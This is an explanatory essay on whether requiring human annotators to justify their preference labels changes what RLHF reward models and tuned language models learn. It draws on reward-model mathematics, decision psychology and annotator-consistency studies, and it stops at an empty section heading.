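# Does requiring annotators to give reasons change the values models learn from feedback?

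## How feedback trains a model, and where reasons can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a large language model, the AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word from a huge body of text. It can then write fluently about almost anything, including things its developers would rather it didn't. So the developers show pairs of its answers to annotators, people they pay or invite to judge, and train the model towards the kind of answer that annotators pick. Each recorded choice is called a preference label.

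Most preference labels come without reasons. The annotator reads a question and two answers, then marks the better one. Some interfaces have a box for notes, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, but the annotator can leave it empty. Requiring a reason could matter in two ways. Annotators who have to explain a choice may choose differently, and developers can use the explanations in training even if writing them didn't change any choices.

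### From a choice to a score

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the basic procedure into four steps. Annotators compare or rank answers. If several people judged the same answers, the developers combine their verdicts. They then train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they use those scores to train the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

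The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that outputs one number where an ordinary language model would output a next word. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of turning scores into predictions about paired comparisons. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert points out, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. For each label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The loss is much larger for confident wrong predictions than for hesitant ones. When annotators split over a pair, the loss is lowest when the model predicts their exact split.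 This happens when A's score minus B's score equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B.

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks whether to put their savings into opening a café. Answer A says candidly that the plan will probably lose money. Answer B cautiously lists things to consider without giving a verdict. If 55 of 100 annotators prefer A, the fitted gap is ln(55/45), about +0.20. If requiring reasons moves ten of them from A to B, only 45 prefer A, the gap becomes about −0.20, and training favours the cautious answer. If requiring reasons instead raised A's majority from 60 to 75, the gap would grow from 0.41 to 1.10, and training would still favour A.

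How much of this a user would notice depends on the last step. Developers train the language model to raise its expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and a number called β sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the optimum for this objective: the tuned model gives each answer its original probability times e^(r/β), up to a rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. The odds of A over B therefore change by a factor of e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With β at 0.1 (another invented value) and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the example comes out like this:

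| Annotators preferring the candid answer | Fitted gap | Odds of candid over cautious after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 100 | −0.20 | 1 to 7.4 |
| 55 of 100 | +0.20 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 60 of 100 | +0.41 | 58 to 1 |
| 75 of 100 | +1.10 | about 59,000 to 1 |

The odds are idealised, since real training may not reach the optimum and a real model can give countless answers. Still, a small β turns a narrow majority of annotators into a large majority of replies. If ten annotators in a hundred switch away from the candid answer, its share of replies falls from about 88% to about 12%.

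The move from 60 to 75 matters even though A wins both times, because a stronger majority on one pair can reverse the ranking on another. A reward model combines every quality of an answer into one number. If candour adds 0.41 to the score and warmth adds 0.8, a warm, evasive answer outscores a blunt, candid one. If the stronger majority raises candour to 1.10, the blunt answer wins.

Few real datasets have a hundred votes on a pair. In HH, from the AI company Anthropic, and PRISM, two widely used collections of preference labels, each prompt has a single annotator, according to a comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). A reward model trained on them can learn a 55-to-45 split only from many similar pairs that different people judged. Coyne notes that when several people judge the same pair, developers can pass on either the percentage or a plain yes or no.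 A majority vote turns 55, 60 and 75 into the same label, and only the drop to 45 changes it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) raises the problem that models then earn the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not the annotators agreed. Some developers discard close calls, so a pair whose result would have changed if annotators had given reasons may never reach the reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for example, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) dropped the 22% of samples whose verdicts averaged about zero.

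Which labels change also matters. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels at random in Anthropic's dataset and retrained two small reward models. The average score gap halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for one model and 33% for the other. Flipping only the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps left the signal largely intact, but flipping only the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly eliminated it in both models. An explanation is presumably also most likely to change an annotator's mind on narrow-gap pairs. So even if requiring reasons changes few labels, it could affect a reward model more than that number suggests.

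### Three routes for a reason

The simplest way that asking for reasons can affect a model is by changing the labels. If people choose differently when asked for a reason, the reward model would come out different even if a developer deleted every explanation afterwards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports random-assignment experiments that show how changes to a task can have this kind of effect, though they did not ask for reasons. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game on a grid and then compared pairs of paths. Displaying extra figures, training people to judge by a particular standard and rewording the question each shifted the choices towards at least one of the standards under study. Some of the shifts carried over into the reward function that an algorithm learned from the choices, although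 training people in one of the standards made the learned function worse. The scoring rules stayed the same throughout, which shows that labels can change without a change in the values behind them. A difference between explained and unexplained labels therefore does not by itself prove that anyone's values changed.

Reasons can also enter through the training text. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, kept the labels unchanged and had a language model write a rationale for each one, explaining why the chosen answer was better. Their training objective rewards the model for favouring the chosen answer over the rejected one and for assigning a high probability to the rationale, with a weight, γ, that sets how much the rationale counts. They report that training this way matched the performance of ordinary training with as little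 as a third of the data, and that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. No annotator reconsidered a label, so the difference came from the added text.

Developers can also use reasons without training a model on them. They can discard labels whose explanations make no sense, or turn recurring considerations into a rubric, a list of criteria that people or models use to score answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces the Community Alignment dataset, which has free-text reasons for 44% of its comparisons, and human auditors checked such explanations for quality. Filtering labels by their explanations favours annotators who explain themselves well, who may not be the ones who judge well.

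A project that collects reasons, drops the bad ones and trains on the rest combines every way that reasons can affect training. If its model then behaves differently, nobody can tell whether the annotators changed their minds or the model learned from the reasons they wrote.

### Forms and timing

Annotators can give reasons in quite different ways. They may highlight the words that decided their judgment, write a sentence or a paragraph, or name the criteria they used, such as accuracy or tone. In guided reflection, a person or a program asks follow-up questions. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, uses a language model to hold a dialogue that helps users put their values into words. Group discussion, unlike writing alone, exposes each annotator to considerations that the others thought of. Studies often combine these forms. In *Understanding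 and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), 48 annotators judged whether one sentence made another likely to be true, then explained their labels in free text and highlighted the words that mattered most.

That order, label first and reason second, is common. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, likewise asked for one or two sentences alongside each choice. A reason given before the choice can shape it, but one given afterwards may be a justification for a choice already made, and people are good at producing those. When Wu secretly showed annotators the answer they had rejected and asked why they had picked it, they missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose.

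In practice, though, asking for a reason after one label can affect the labels that follow. An annotator who has explained the first label knows that the second will need explaining too, and may read more carefully because of it. *e-ViL* (2021), a collection of explained judgments about images and sentences, conjectures that having to justify a label in writing probably makes people pay more attention, and so makes the label more likely to be correct. If the benefit comes from attention, other ways of getting people to concentrate might work equally well.

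### More consistent, different, more defensible

People who favour asking for reasons tend to expect better judgments, which could mean at least three things.

Requiring reasons may make judgments more consistent. This could mean that the same person gives the same answer next week (stability), different people give the same answer (agreement), or one person treats similar cases alike (coherence). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suspect that annotators often form their preferences on the spot. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, they propose four checks on a single person: repeat the item later, reword it, change the order of presentation, and try other items that involve the same value. These checks would not reveal that two annotators have different ideas of "helpful" if each applied their own with perfect consistency. Judgments can also become consistent because everyone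 falls back on a rule that is easy to state, such as preferring the shorter answer.

Requiring reasons may change annotators' rankings, so that an answer that used to win now loses. This outcome bears most directly on learned values, meaning how a trained model ranks answers or behaves when considerations such as candour, caution and neutrality conflict. A change in ranking and a gain in consistency can each occur without the other.

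Or judgments may become more defensible, meaning that they survive objections or that the people who made them still endorse them on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which people still support an outcome when they look back on it with their later preferences, so the result depends on when they are asked. A later view doesn't always deserve more weight than an earlier one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones, and argues that developers need to understand why a person's view changed before deciding which view to follow.

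Whether a more reflective label is better depends on the annotator's role. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgment, those who supply evidence and those who have authority as representatives of the public. If annotators stand in for the designers, a reason helps when it brings the label closer to what the designers would have said. If they supply evidence of what the public finds offensive, careful reflection may make the label less accurate, because most of the public has not reflected. High agreement is a sensible goal for annotators who stand in for the designers, but it would be a warning sign among people who represent a divided population.

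### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would randomly assign annotators to two groups. Both would judge the same pairs of answers, but only one would have to explain its choices. Researchers would discard the explanations and train a reward model on each group's labels, using the same architecture, the same settings and several random starts. They would then compare the models' scores on pairs that none of the models had seen. Many of those pairs should be contested, such as ones that set candour against kindness or caution against usefulness. The rest should be easy, to show whether explaining merely made annotators more careful.

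A few additions would make the result easier to interpret. People change their answers anyway. When ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons three days later for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they made the same choice only 68% of the time. Changes in both directions can cancel out, so requiring reasons should count as having an effect only if it produces a net shift larger than the difference between two models trained on random halves of the unexplained labels. To control for the time spent writing, a third group could spend as long on each pair without writing anything. Training another reward model on both the labels and the explanations would measure what the text adds.

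Accuracy at predicting held-out labels is a crude way to compare models, since it fell by less than one percentage point when Wu flipped 10% of labels. Results can also depend on how judges evaluate answers. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), models tuned on rankings did better when the evaluators ranked answers, and models tuned on ratings did better when the evaluators rated them. A model trained on explained labels might likewise do better with judges who have to explain themselves, so judges who explain and judges who don't should each assess both that model and the one trained without explanations.

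Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, ran a similar experiment on a different task. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a job that involved marking 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The versions differed only in whether the two questions appeared on the same screen and which came first, yet the share of hate-speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%. The researchers then trained separate classifiers on each version's labels, and the classifiers' predictions also differed. For offensive language, agreement between them ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The study didn't require annotators to give reasons, and a tweet classifier is very different from a chatbot. But if moving a question to another screen can affect a trained model, requiring reasons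 plausibly could too.

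## What theories of preference and reasoning predict

Whether a request for reasons should change an annotator's choice depends on whether the annotator already had a preference. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic describes three views of how people report preferences. People may have preferences and know them exactly, have preferences but sometimes misread them, or form preferences only when asked. Most of the evidence he reviews supports the third view.

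### Preferences that exist before the question

Economists traditionally assume that people can rank their options and that the ranking doesn't depend on how they are asked for it. The second assumption is called procedure invariance. If it holds, annotators who must give reasons should choose the same labels as those who needn't, apart from mistakes. An annotator who misread the candid answer about the café might notice while writing, but correcting the label would only make it match the preference they already had. The explanations would still be useful, because a label alone doesn't show whether the annotator preferred the candid answer for its candour or because it was shorter.

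Ghafouri and colleagues point out that RLHF assumes this picture. They think the assumption is reasonable when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, already have a stable view and use an interface that doesn't distort it. These conditions probably hold when annotators choose between a good answer and a plainly bad one. Ghafouri and colleagues are much less confident in the assumption for questions of harm, neutrality or tact.

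Psychologists have found that people violate procedure invariance. In a study published in 1973, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. The first gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The second gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put a higher price on the second 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second.

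Some economists suspected that the preference reversals came from a mistake. David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to address thirteen objections, including that the original experimenters were psychologists, and the reversals persisted. Slovic's explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when they name a price and more on the odds when they choose.

### Preferences that people build while answering

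If people form a preference as they answer, requiring a reason could change it, and one of Slovic's examples suggests the change would favour the option that is better on the most important attribute. Respondents chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and colleagues concluded that people rely on the most important attribute when they choose, partly because such a choice is easy to justify to themselves and others.

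Having to write down the justification should strengthen that pull. Labels should move towards answers with an important advantage that is easy to name, such as accuracy, and away from answers that are better in ways people struggle to describe, such as tone. This is an extrapolation, because the road-safety study varied how people expressed a preference, not whether they had to explain it. The prediction also leaves open which café answer would gain, because candour and caution both sound respectable. The annotation guidelines might settle this if they rank one above the other. A preference label is already a choice, so unexplained labels may contain some of this pull. Requiring reasons might then change scores on a scale more than choices between two answers.

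Economists eventually got rid of preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can apparently learn to be consistent when inconsistency is penalized. Annotators get plenty of repetition, but nobody tells them later how the advice they preferred turned out.

Preferences that people construct while deciding may also not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that the changes people made to their preferences while working towards a decision had disappeared a week later, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment. This supports the idea that people construct preferences as they decide, but it also means that they had some baseline to return to. If writing a reason has the same effect, the label permanently records a view that the annotator held for 15 minutes or less.

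Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, accept that people construct preferences and propose guidelines, a "building code", for measuring them well. They see measurement as helping to form preferences rather than uncovering existing ones. If they are right, developers have no neutral way to collect labels, and leaving reasons out is as much a design decision as asking for them.

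### Answers with no preference behind them

Some people answer survey questions without having an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that this was true of many respondents in a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Answers given without a real opinion became known as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the pattern of answers shifts dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know".

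Critics attributed the unstable answers to vague questions, which can get inconsistent answers even from people with firm opinions. Converse's best evidence against this was that people who had raised an issue unprompted answered the same questions much more consistently. Kinder (2006), in *Belief systems today*, still suggests that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much study as missing ones. Annotation may also be easier than Converse's survey. An annotator compares two actual answers, while Converse's least stable item asked about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power.

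Ghafouri and colleagues borrow an intermediate position from the political scientist John Zaller, that people hold a mixture of considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On this view, requiring reasons should make answers steadier if writing brings more considerations to mind, but more one-sided if it fixes attention on the first one that fits into a sentence.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

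All of this assumes that looking for reasons helps to settle the choice. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) proposes a social intuitionist model, which argues that moral judgments usually come from a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, and that the person then looks for reasons to defend the verdict. He illustrates it with a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn them at once. They bring up inbreeding, remember the contraception, bring up emotional harm, remember that there wasn't any, and often end by saying that they just know it's wrong.

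An annotator who dislikes the candid café answer on sight should therefore still reject it after writing a paragraph about it. The paragraph may be sensible but have nothing to do with the choice. Haidt allows that people can sometimes reason past a first reaction if it is weak and they have attention to spare, and that imagining somebody else's position can trigger a competing reaction. So labels should change mostly on close calls, the narrow-gap pairs that mattered so much to Wu's reward models. Haidt also cites experiments in which making people search for reasons temporarily changed their attitudes. He counts this against interviews as a way to find out what people really believe.

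Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, replies that people can stop an initial feeling from becoming a judgment. In one experiment that Fine describes, participants saw words for good or bad personality traits and then formed an impression of someone. The words generally influenced the impression, except among participants who had a motive to be accurate and didn't have to rehearse a string of digits at the same time. The experiment didn't involve written reasons, but it suggests that requiring them could change labels if it makes annotators care about being right and leaves them time to think. Someone hurrying through a long batch might write a reason without reconsidering the label. Fine adds that a snap judgment can be a product of earlier reasoning, so an annotator who has spent weeks with the guidelines may still be applying them when reacting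 instantly.

Even sincere annotators may not know why they chose an answer. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which people wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had a free choice, and moved towards the position they had defended. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. An annotator could likewise change their mind while writing an explanation and feel sure they had held the same view all along.

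Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgments by working out what would plausibly have caused them. Their explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Annotators should then be fairly reliable when they chose an answer for its accuracy, but they should rarely report that they chose one because it came first on the screen. A model trained on their explanations would learn a common theory of what makes answers good, which might be useful but isn't the same as what influenced their choices.

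The best recent evidence suggests that people have more insight into their own choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) reports a set of studies in which people chose between options with several attributes. It compared the weight people said they gave each attribute with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants correctly identified the method they had used to choose, two to three times the rate expected by chance. A sample of decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their own weights. But these were controlled choices, and researchers can only fit weights to attributes they have identified. Two chatbot answers differ in many ways, and an annotator may never notice the difference that determined their preference.

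### Reasoning as a way of arguing

In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, Mercier and Sperber share much of Haidt's low opinion of people who reason alone, because such people look for support for their own side and don't examine it very hard. Unlike Haidt, they expect good arguments to change minds when somebody else objects. Their theory, often called the argumentative theory of reasoning, implies that annotators' labels should improve less when they write reasons alone than when they discuss the labels with someone who disagrees.

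Their evidence includes a test of nine-year-olds. John opens a door and accidentally smashes six cups that he couldn't have known were behind it. David breaks one cup while climbing up to take some sweets. Most of the children thought John was naughtier. When children who disagreed discussed it in pairs, they were five times more likely to end up thinking that David was naughtier. Mercier and Sperber chose children because adults agree on the answer. For most contested pairs of chatbot responses, there is no agreed answer to check the discussion against.

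Annotators who agree after a discussion may also have been swayed by their colleagues' positions rather than their arguments. In Haidt's model, just knowing that friends hold a view pulls people towards it. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing some annotators their colleagues' reasons and others only their colleagues' votes. Mercier and Sperber also accept that arguments often fail to persuade people for good reasons. A person who trusts certain experts will assume that those experts could answer an objection the person can't. Discussion may therefore change few annotators' minds on pairs about politics, where people trust different authorities.

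Solitary justification may still have some effect. Mercier and Sperber describe a 1970s experiment in which students chose whether to watch an old comedy next to a person wearing heavy metal braces or next to a person with no visible disability. When the two screens showed different films, the students consistently chose the film that let them avoid the person with braces. When both showed the same film, they were much less likely to avoid that person, because they had no excuse. Having to give a reason might similarly discourage an annotator from rejecting an answer for using a dialect they look down on. Or the annotator might call the answer "unclear", roughly as the students used the choice of film as an excuse.

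### What a request for reasons does to each kind of label

Each of these theories could be right about some labels and wrong about others. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types (non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences) and discuss how to detect and handle each. Asking for reasons would probably affect each type differently.

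With a non-attitude, such as a score for a routine greeting, the best outcome is that the annotator admits to having no preference, so the form has to allow that answer. Otherwise the annotator must invent a reason, which could make the data worse. When annotators choose at random, the reward model learns a gap near zero between the two answers. But if hundreds of annotators with no preference all use the same convenient reason, that the shorter answer is "more concise", and choose accordingly, the model learns to be brief. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, which would be harder if each came with a plausible explanation.

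A constructed preference arises when the content does engage the annotator but supports more than one reasonable reading. The same annotator can find a neutral answer to a controversial question balanced one day and evasive another. Writing a reason probably makes the annotator commit to one reading. If they happen to choose the same reading every time, their judgments become more stable, but may not reflect any value they held beforehand more closely.

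Measurement artifacts come from faults in the task or in how people carry it out. An annotator might misread an answer, or take "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when the developers meant informative. Written reasons should be most useful here, especially for revealing misunderstood criteria, which consistency checks miss. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing people about how they understand the criteria, and a sentence of explanation is a quicker substitute. Requiring reasons can also create artifacts, for instance if a slow writer picks whichever answer is easier to explain.

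Asking annotators for a reason should not change a genuine preference, and the reason adds information about it. But people can't put some of their preferences into words, and Mercier and Sperber note that failing to defend an intuition doesn't make it irrational. If annotators abandon such judgments for ones they can defend, developers lose some of their best data.

Real datasets presumably contain all four types. Even if a study finds no change in the average label, requiring reasons might have corrected some misreadings and introduced an equal number of invented preferences.

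### When a changed label is a better one

Suppose that requiring reasons does move ten annotators in a hundred from the candid café answer to the cautious one. Psychology can't say whether that is progress, because it depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have. The evidence role needs splitting in two, since annotators may be informing the developers about facts or about what a community thinks. Applied to the café, the roles give these results:

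| What the annotators are there to do | The shift is an improvement if | The shift is interference if |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | the designers would also have picked the cautious answer | the designers wanted frankness and explaining made people timid |
| Supply evidence about facts | the candid answer was wrong about the café's chances | the candid answer was right |
| Supply evidence about a community's views | the developers want people's considered opinions | the developers want people's ordinary reactions |
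| Exercise authority | the ten changed their minds freely | the form of the request steered them |

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, an early and influential use of RLHF, is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and agreeing with them less than 75% of the time counted against prospective annotators. In a project like that, the designers can use written reasons to check that annotators have understood the job, and can overrule anyone whose reason doesn't convince them.

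Coyne compares a randomly chosen, representative group of annotators to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developers. Its members' votes count because of who they are, however well or badly they argue. A developer who discarded votes with weak explanations would take away the independence that gave the group its authority. A compulsory essay could also make the group less representative before anyone voted, by driving away people who dislike writing. Coyne also warns about companies that advertise outside judgment while keeping control themselves, because this can seem to shift responsibility for harm away from the designers. A company that invited the public to vote and then kept only the votes with reasons it likes would be an example.

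Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. Judging whether a medication dose is correct requires evidence about facts, while judging whether quoting the offensive words in a popular song is offensive requires evidence about community standards. Coyne thinks authority should settle whether a model takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election, because refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy even though the fact is clear. A single rule about reasons seems unlikely to suit all three, because a pharmacist can check the explanation of a dosage judgment, but a lyric can offend people even if they can't explain why.

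Philosophers have a more general account of when a change of mind is an improvement. Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, involves what Norman Daniels calls "working back and forth among our considered judgments" about cases, the principles behind them and any relevant theory. People revise any of these until they fit together acceptably. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), which quotes Daniels, distinguishes this reasoned change from arbitrary change, in which someone judges the same act differently a week later without having learned anything.

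An annotator might pick the candid café answer, writing that people deserve the truth about their money, and then pick the gentler answer for the next user, who has already signed the lease. Her principle now conflicts with her second choice. She can limit the principle to decisions people can still change, or she can revise one of the choices. There is more reason to call a label change an improvement if it resolves such a conflict than if it comes from nervousness about having to give a reason. But writing one sentence about one pair gives her little chance to find and resolve these conflicts. Developers who wanted more of this reflection could show annotators their earlier choices beside the principles they gave, and let them revise either.

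Coherence isn't enough to make a judgment right, though. Mercier and Sperber give the example of Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal while nearly two hundred enslaved people ran his plantation. He reconciled the two with elaborate arguments that Black people were inferior. A defender of reflective equilibrium can fairly reply that these arguments would have failed if Jefferson had tested them against evidence and people who disagreed. But that kind of testing is far more than an annotator can do alone with a text box.

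Reaching equilibrium also does not settle whose judgment the model should follow. Suppose the ten annotators switched to caution because they found a principle that fitted all their other choices. A developer who wanted to know how the public ordinarily reacts should still use their first labels, but one who had left the decision to them should use their second, even if the company's own designers preferred the candid answer.

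## How stable unexplained ratings are, and whether later reasons explain them

Requiring reasons can make annotators more consistent only if they contradict themselves without it, and they often do. In the three-day retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators made the same choice 68% of the time, and they were more consistent when their original preference was strong. Those who had called an answer "much better" picked it again in 34 of 46 cases. Those who had called it "slightly better" did so in only 17 of 29, although some of the other 12 may have moved only to "about the same". The researchers then built their reward model from the clear preferences alone, which gave them steadier labels but excluded the close calls.

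### The same choice on another day

*Moral Change or Noise?* has far more participants, though they weren't judging chatbots. In sessions about two days apart, they chose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of children, drinking habits and violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

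The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and much less consistent when the features were evenly split. These people kept coming back and passed every attention check, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the variation.

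The 20% figure is how often people departed from their own most common answer, whereas the chatbot study measured how often two answers to the same question differed. If someone gives their less common answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, any two of their answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, which is the same as the rate in the chatbot study. People may therefore be no less consistent when comparing chatbot answers than when making hard choices about kidneys.

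People's judgments were less stable on cases they found difficult, and less stable overall if they considered many features. Those who took longer to answer were also slightly less stable, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. This fits poorly with the idea that more thought produces steadier judgments. But the researchers estimated difficulty with a simple formula, and people may have slowed down because of complications it missed.

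Some participants also seemed to change how they decided. Those with the most stable answers relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. The researchers couldn't tell from the choices whether these participants were working out what they cared about or getting tired, and they argue that future studies need to collect people's reasons.

After the fifth session, participants scored and ranked the influence of each feature, and could describe their strategy in their own words. The researchers compared these reports with the weights they inferred from each person's choices. Surprisingly, the gap between the scores and the inferred weights appears to have been largest among the people with the most stable answers. They seem to have based their choices on a few features but reported that several others mattered too. The difference between groups was of borderline significance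 (p = 0.05), and there was no significant difference for the rankings or the written strategies.

So an annotator who chooses consistently may still explain those choices poorly. If someone always chooses the patient with more years to gain but also mentions children, drinking and the waiting list, a model trained on the explanation would learn to weigh factors that hardly affected the choice. This is compatible with the fairly high correlations between stated and fitted weights in the introspection research described earlier, because people can know roughly what matters most to them and still exaggerate the importance of other factors.

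The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their apparent decision process than for people who were stable in both. If giving reasons made the unstable group more stable, prediction should improve, but it would also improve if they all adopted a crude rule.

### Similar prompts, different scores

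Hardly any public datasets include two ratings of the same item by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues instead searched two datasets for pairs of similar prompts that one person had scored. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers. In *PluriHarms* (2026), American annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, without seeing an answer to it. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

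These figures probably overstate how often people changed their minds. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the rest, people may have liked one answer more than the other. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and four differed in ways that ought to affect a harm rating. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details the school keeps. The inconsistency rate also depends heavily on what counts as a repeat. An appendix reports a rate of 55% for a much larger pool of PRISM pairs.

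The exact repeats are more convincing. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave the same answer from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In the second case, a sentence of explanation might have shown whether the annotator found the answer balanced or evasive each time. The study doesn't report how many exact repeats got similar scores, so readers can't calculate how often scores changed this much.

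The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to annotators having no real preference and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were in the no-preference group. This was almost inevitable, because one criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content.

PluriHarms allows a cleaner test of wording, because three of the seven pairs made what one researcher judged to be the same request in different words. In 71% of cases the same person's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls. However, someone other than the researcher might see a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and suppressing an automatic shutdown.

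The average scores for the two reactor prompts were 80 and 65, so the wording pushed annotators in a common direction. Adding annotators wouldn't remove this kind of shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, similarly argue that working under the same strain could push all annotators' preferences the same way, and that the reward model would learn the shift. They propose an audit to look for this but have no data yet.

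### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and moves mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. This is their most important claim for model training because it would mean that inconsistency changes what the model learns instead of just adding noise.

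The filter doesn't use repeated prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then compared that with how much the same annotator's scores varied across random groups of prompts of the same size:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random group

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1. The researchers split the annotators at the median, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average.

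The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The published 18.6% also looks too high. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, the majority verdict flipped on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (about 11%) when the researchers used only the consistent half, and on 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. Adding the two counts gives 28 prompts, or about 18.7%, which is close to the published figure.

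Even 11% would matter for a safety dataset, but the ratio may not measure instability. An annotator who thinks some privacy questions are harmless and others are dangerous will give widely varying scores within that theme, so she gets a high ratio even if she would give the same scores next week. She will also tend to have a lower average harm rating than an annotator who rates every privacy question at 90 and gets a low ratio. This could produce the link between "inconsistency" and leniency even if nobody changed their mind. A filter based on the ratio could therefore remove the annotators who make the finest distinctions.

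The result also doesn't imply that requiring reasons would make annotators stricter, because it comes from comparing different people, and the strict ones may differ from the lenient ones in many ways. The demographic and psychological traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so developers couldn't use those traits to screen for it when recruiting. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering on the ratio produces a better reward model.

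### One answer at a time or two side by side

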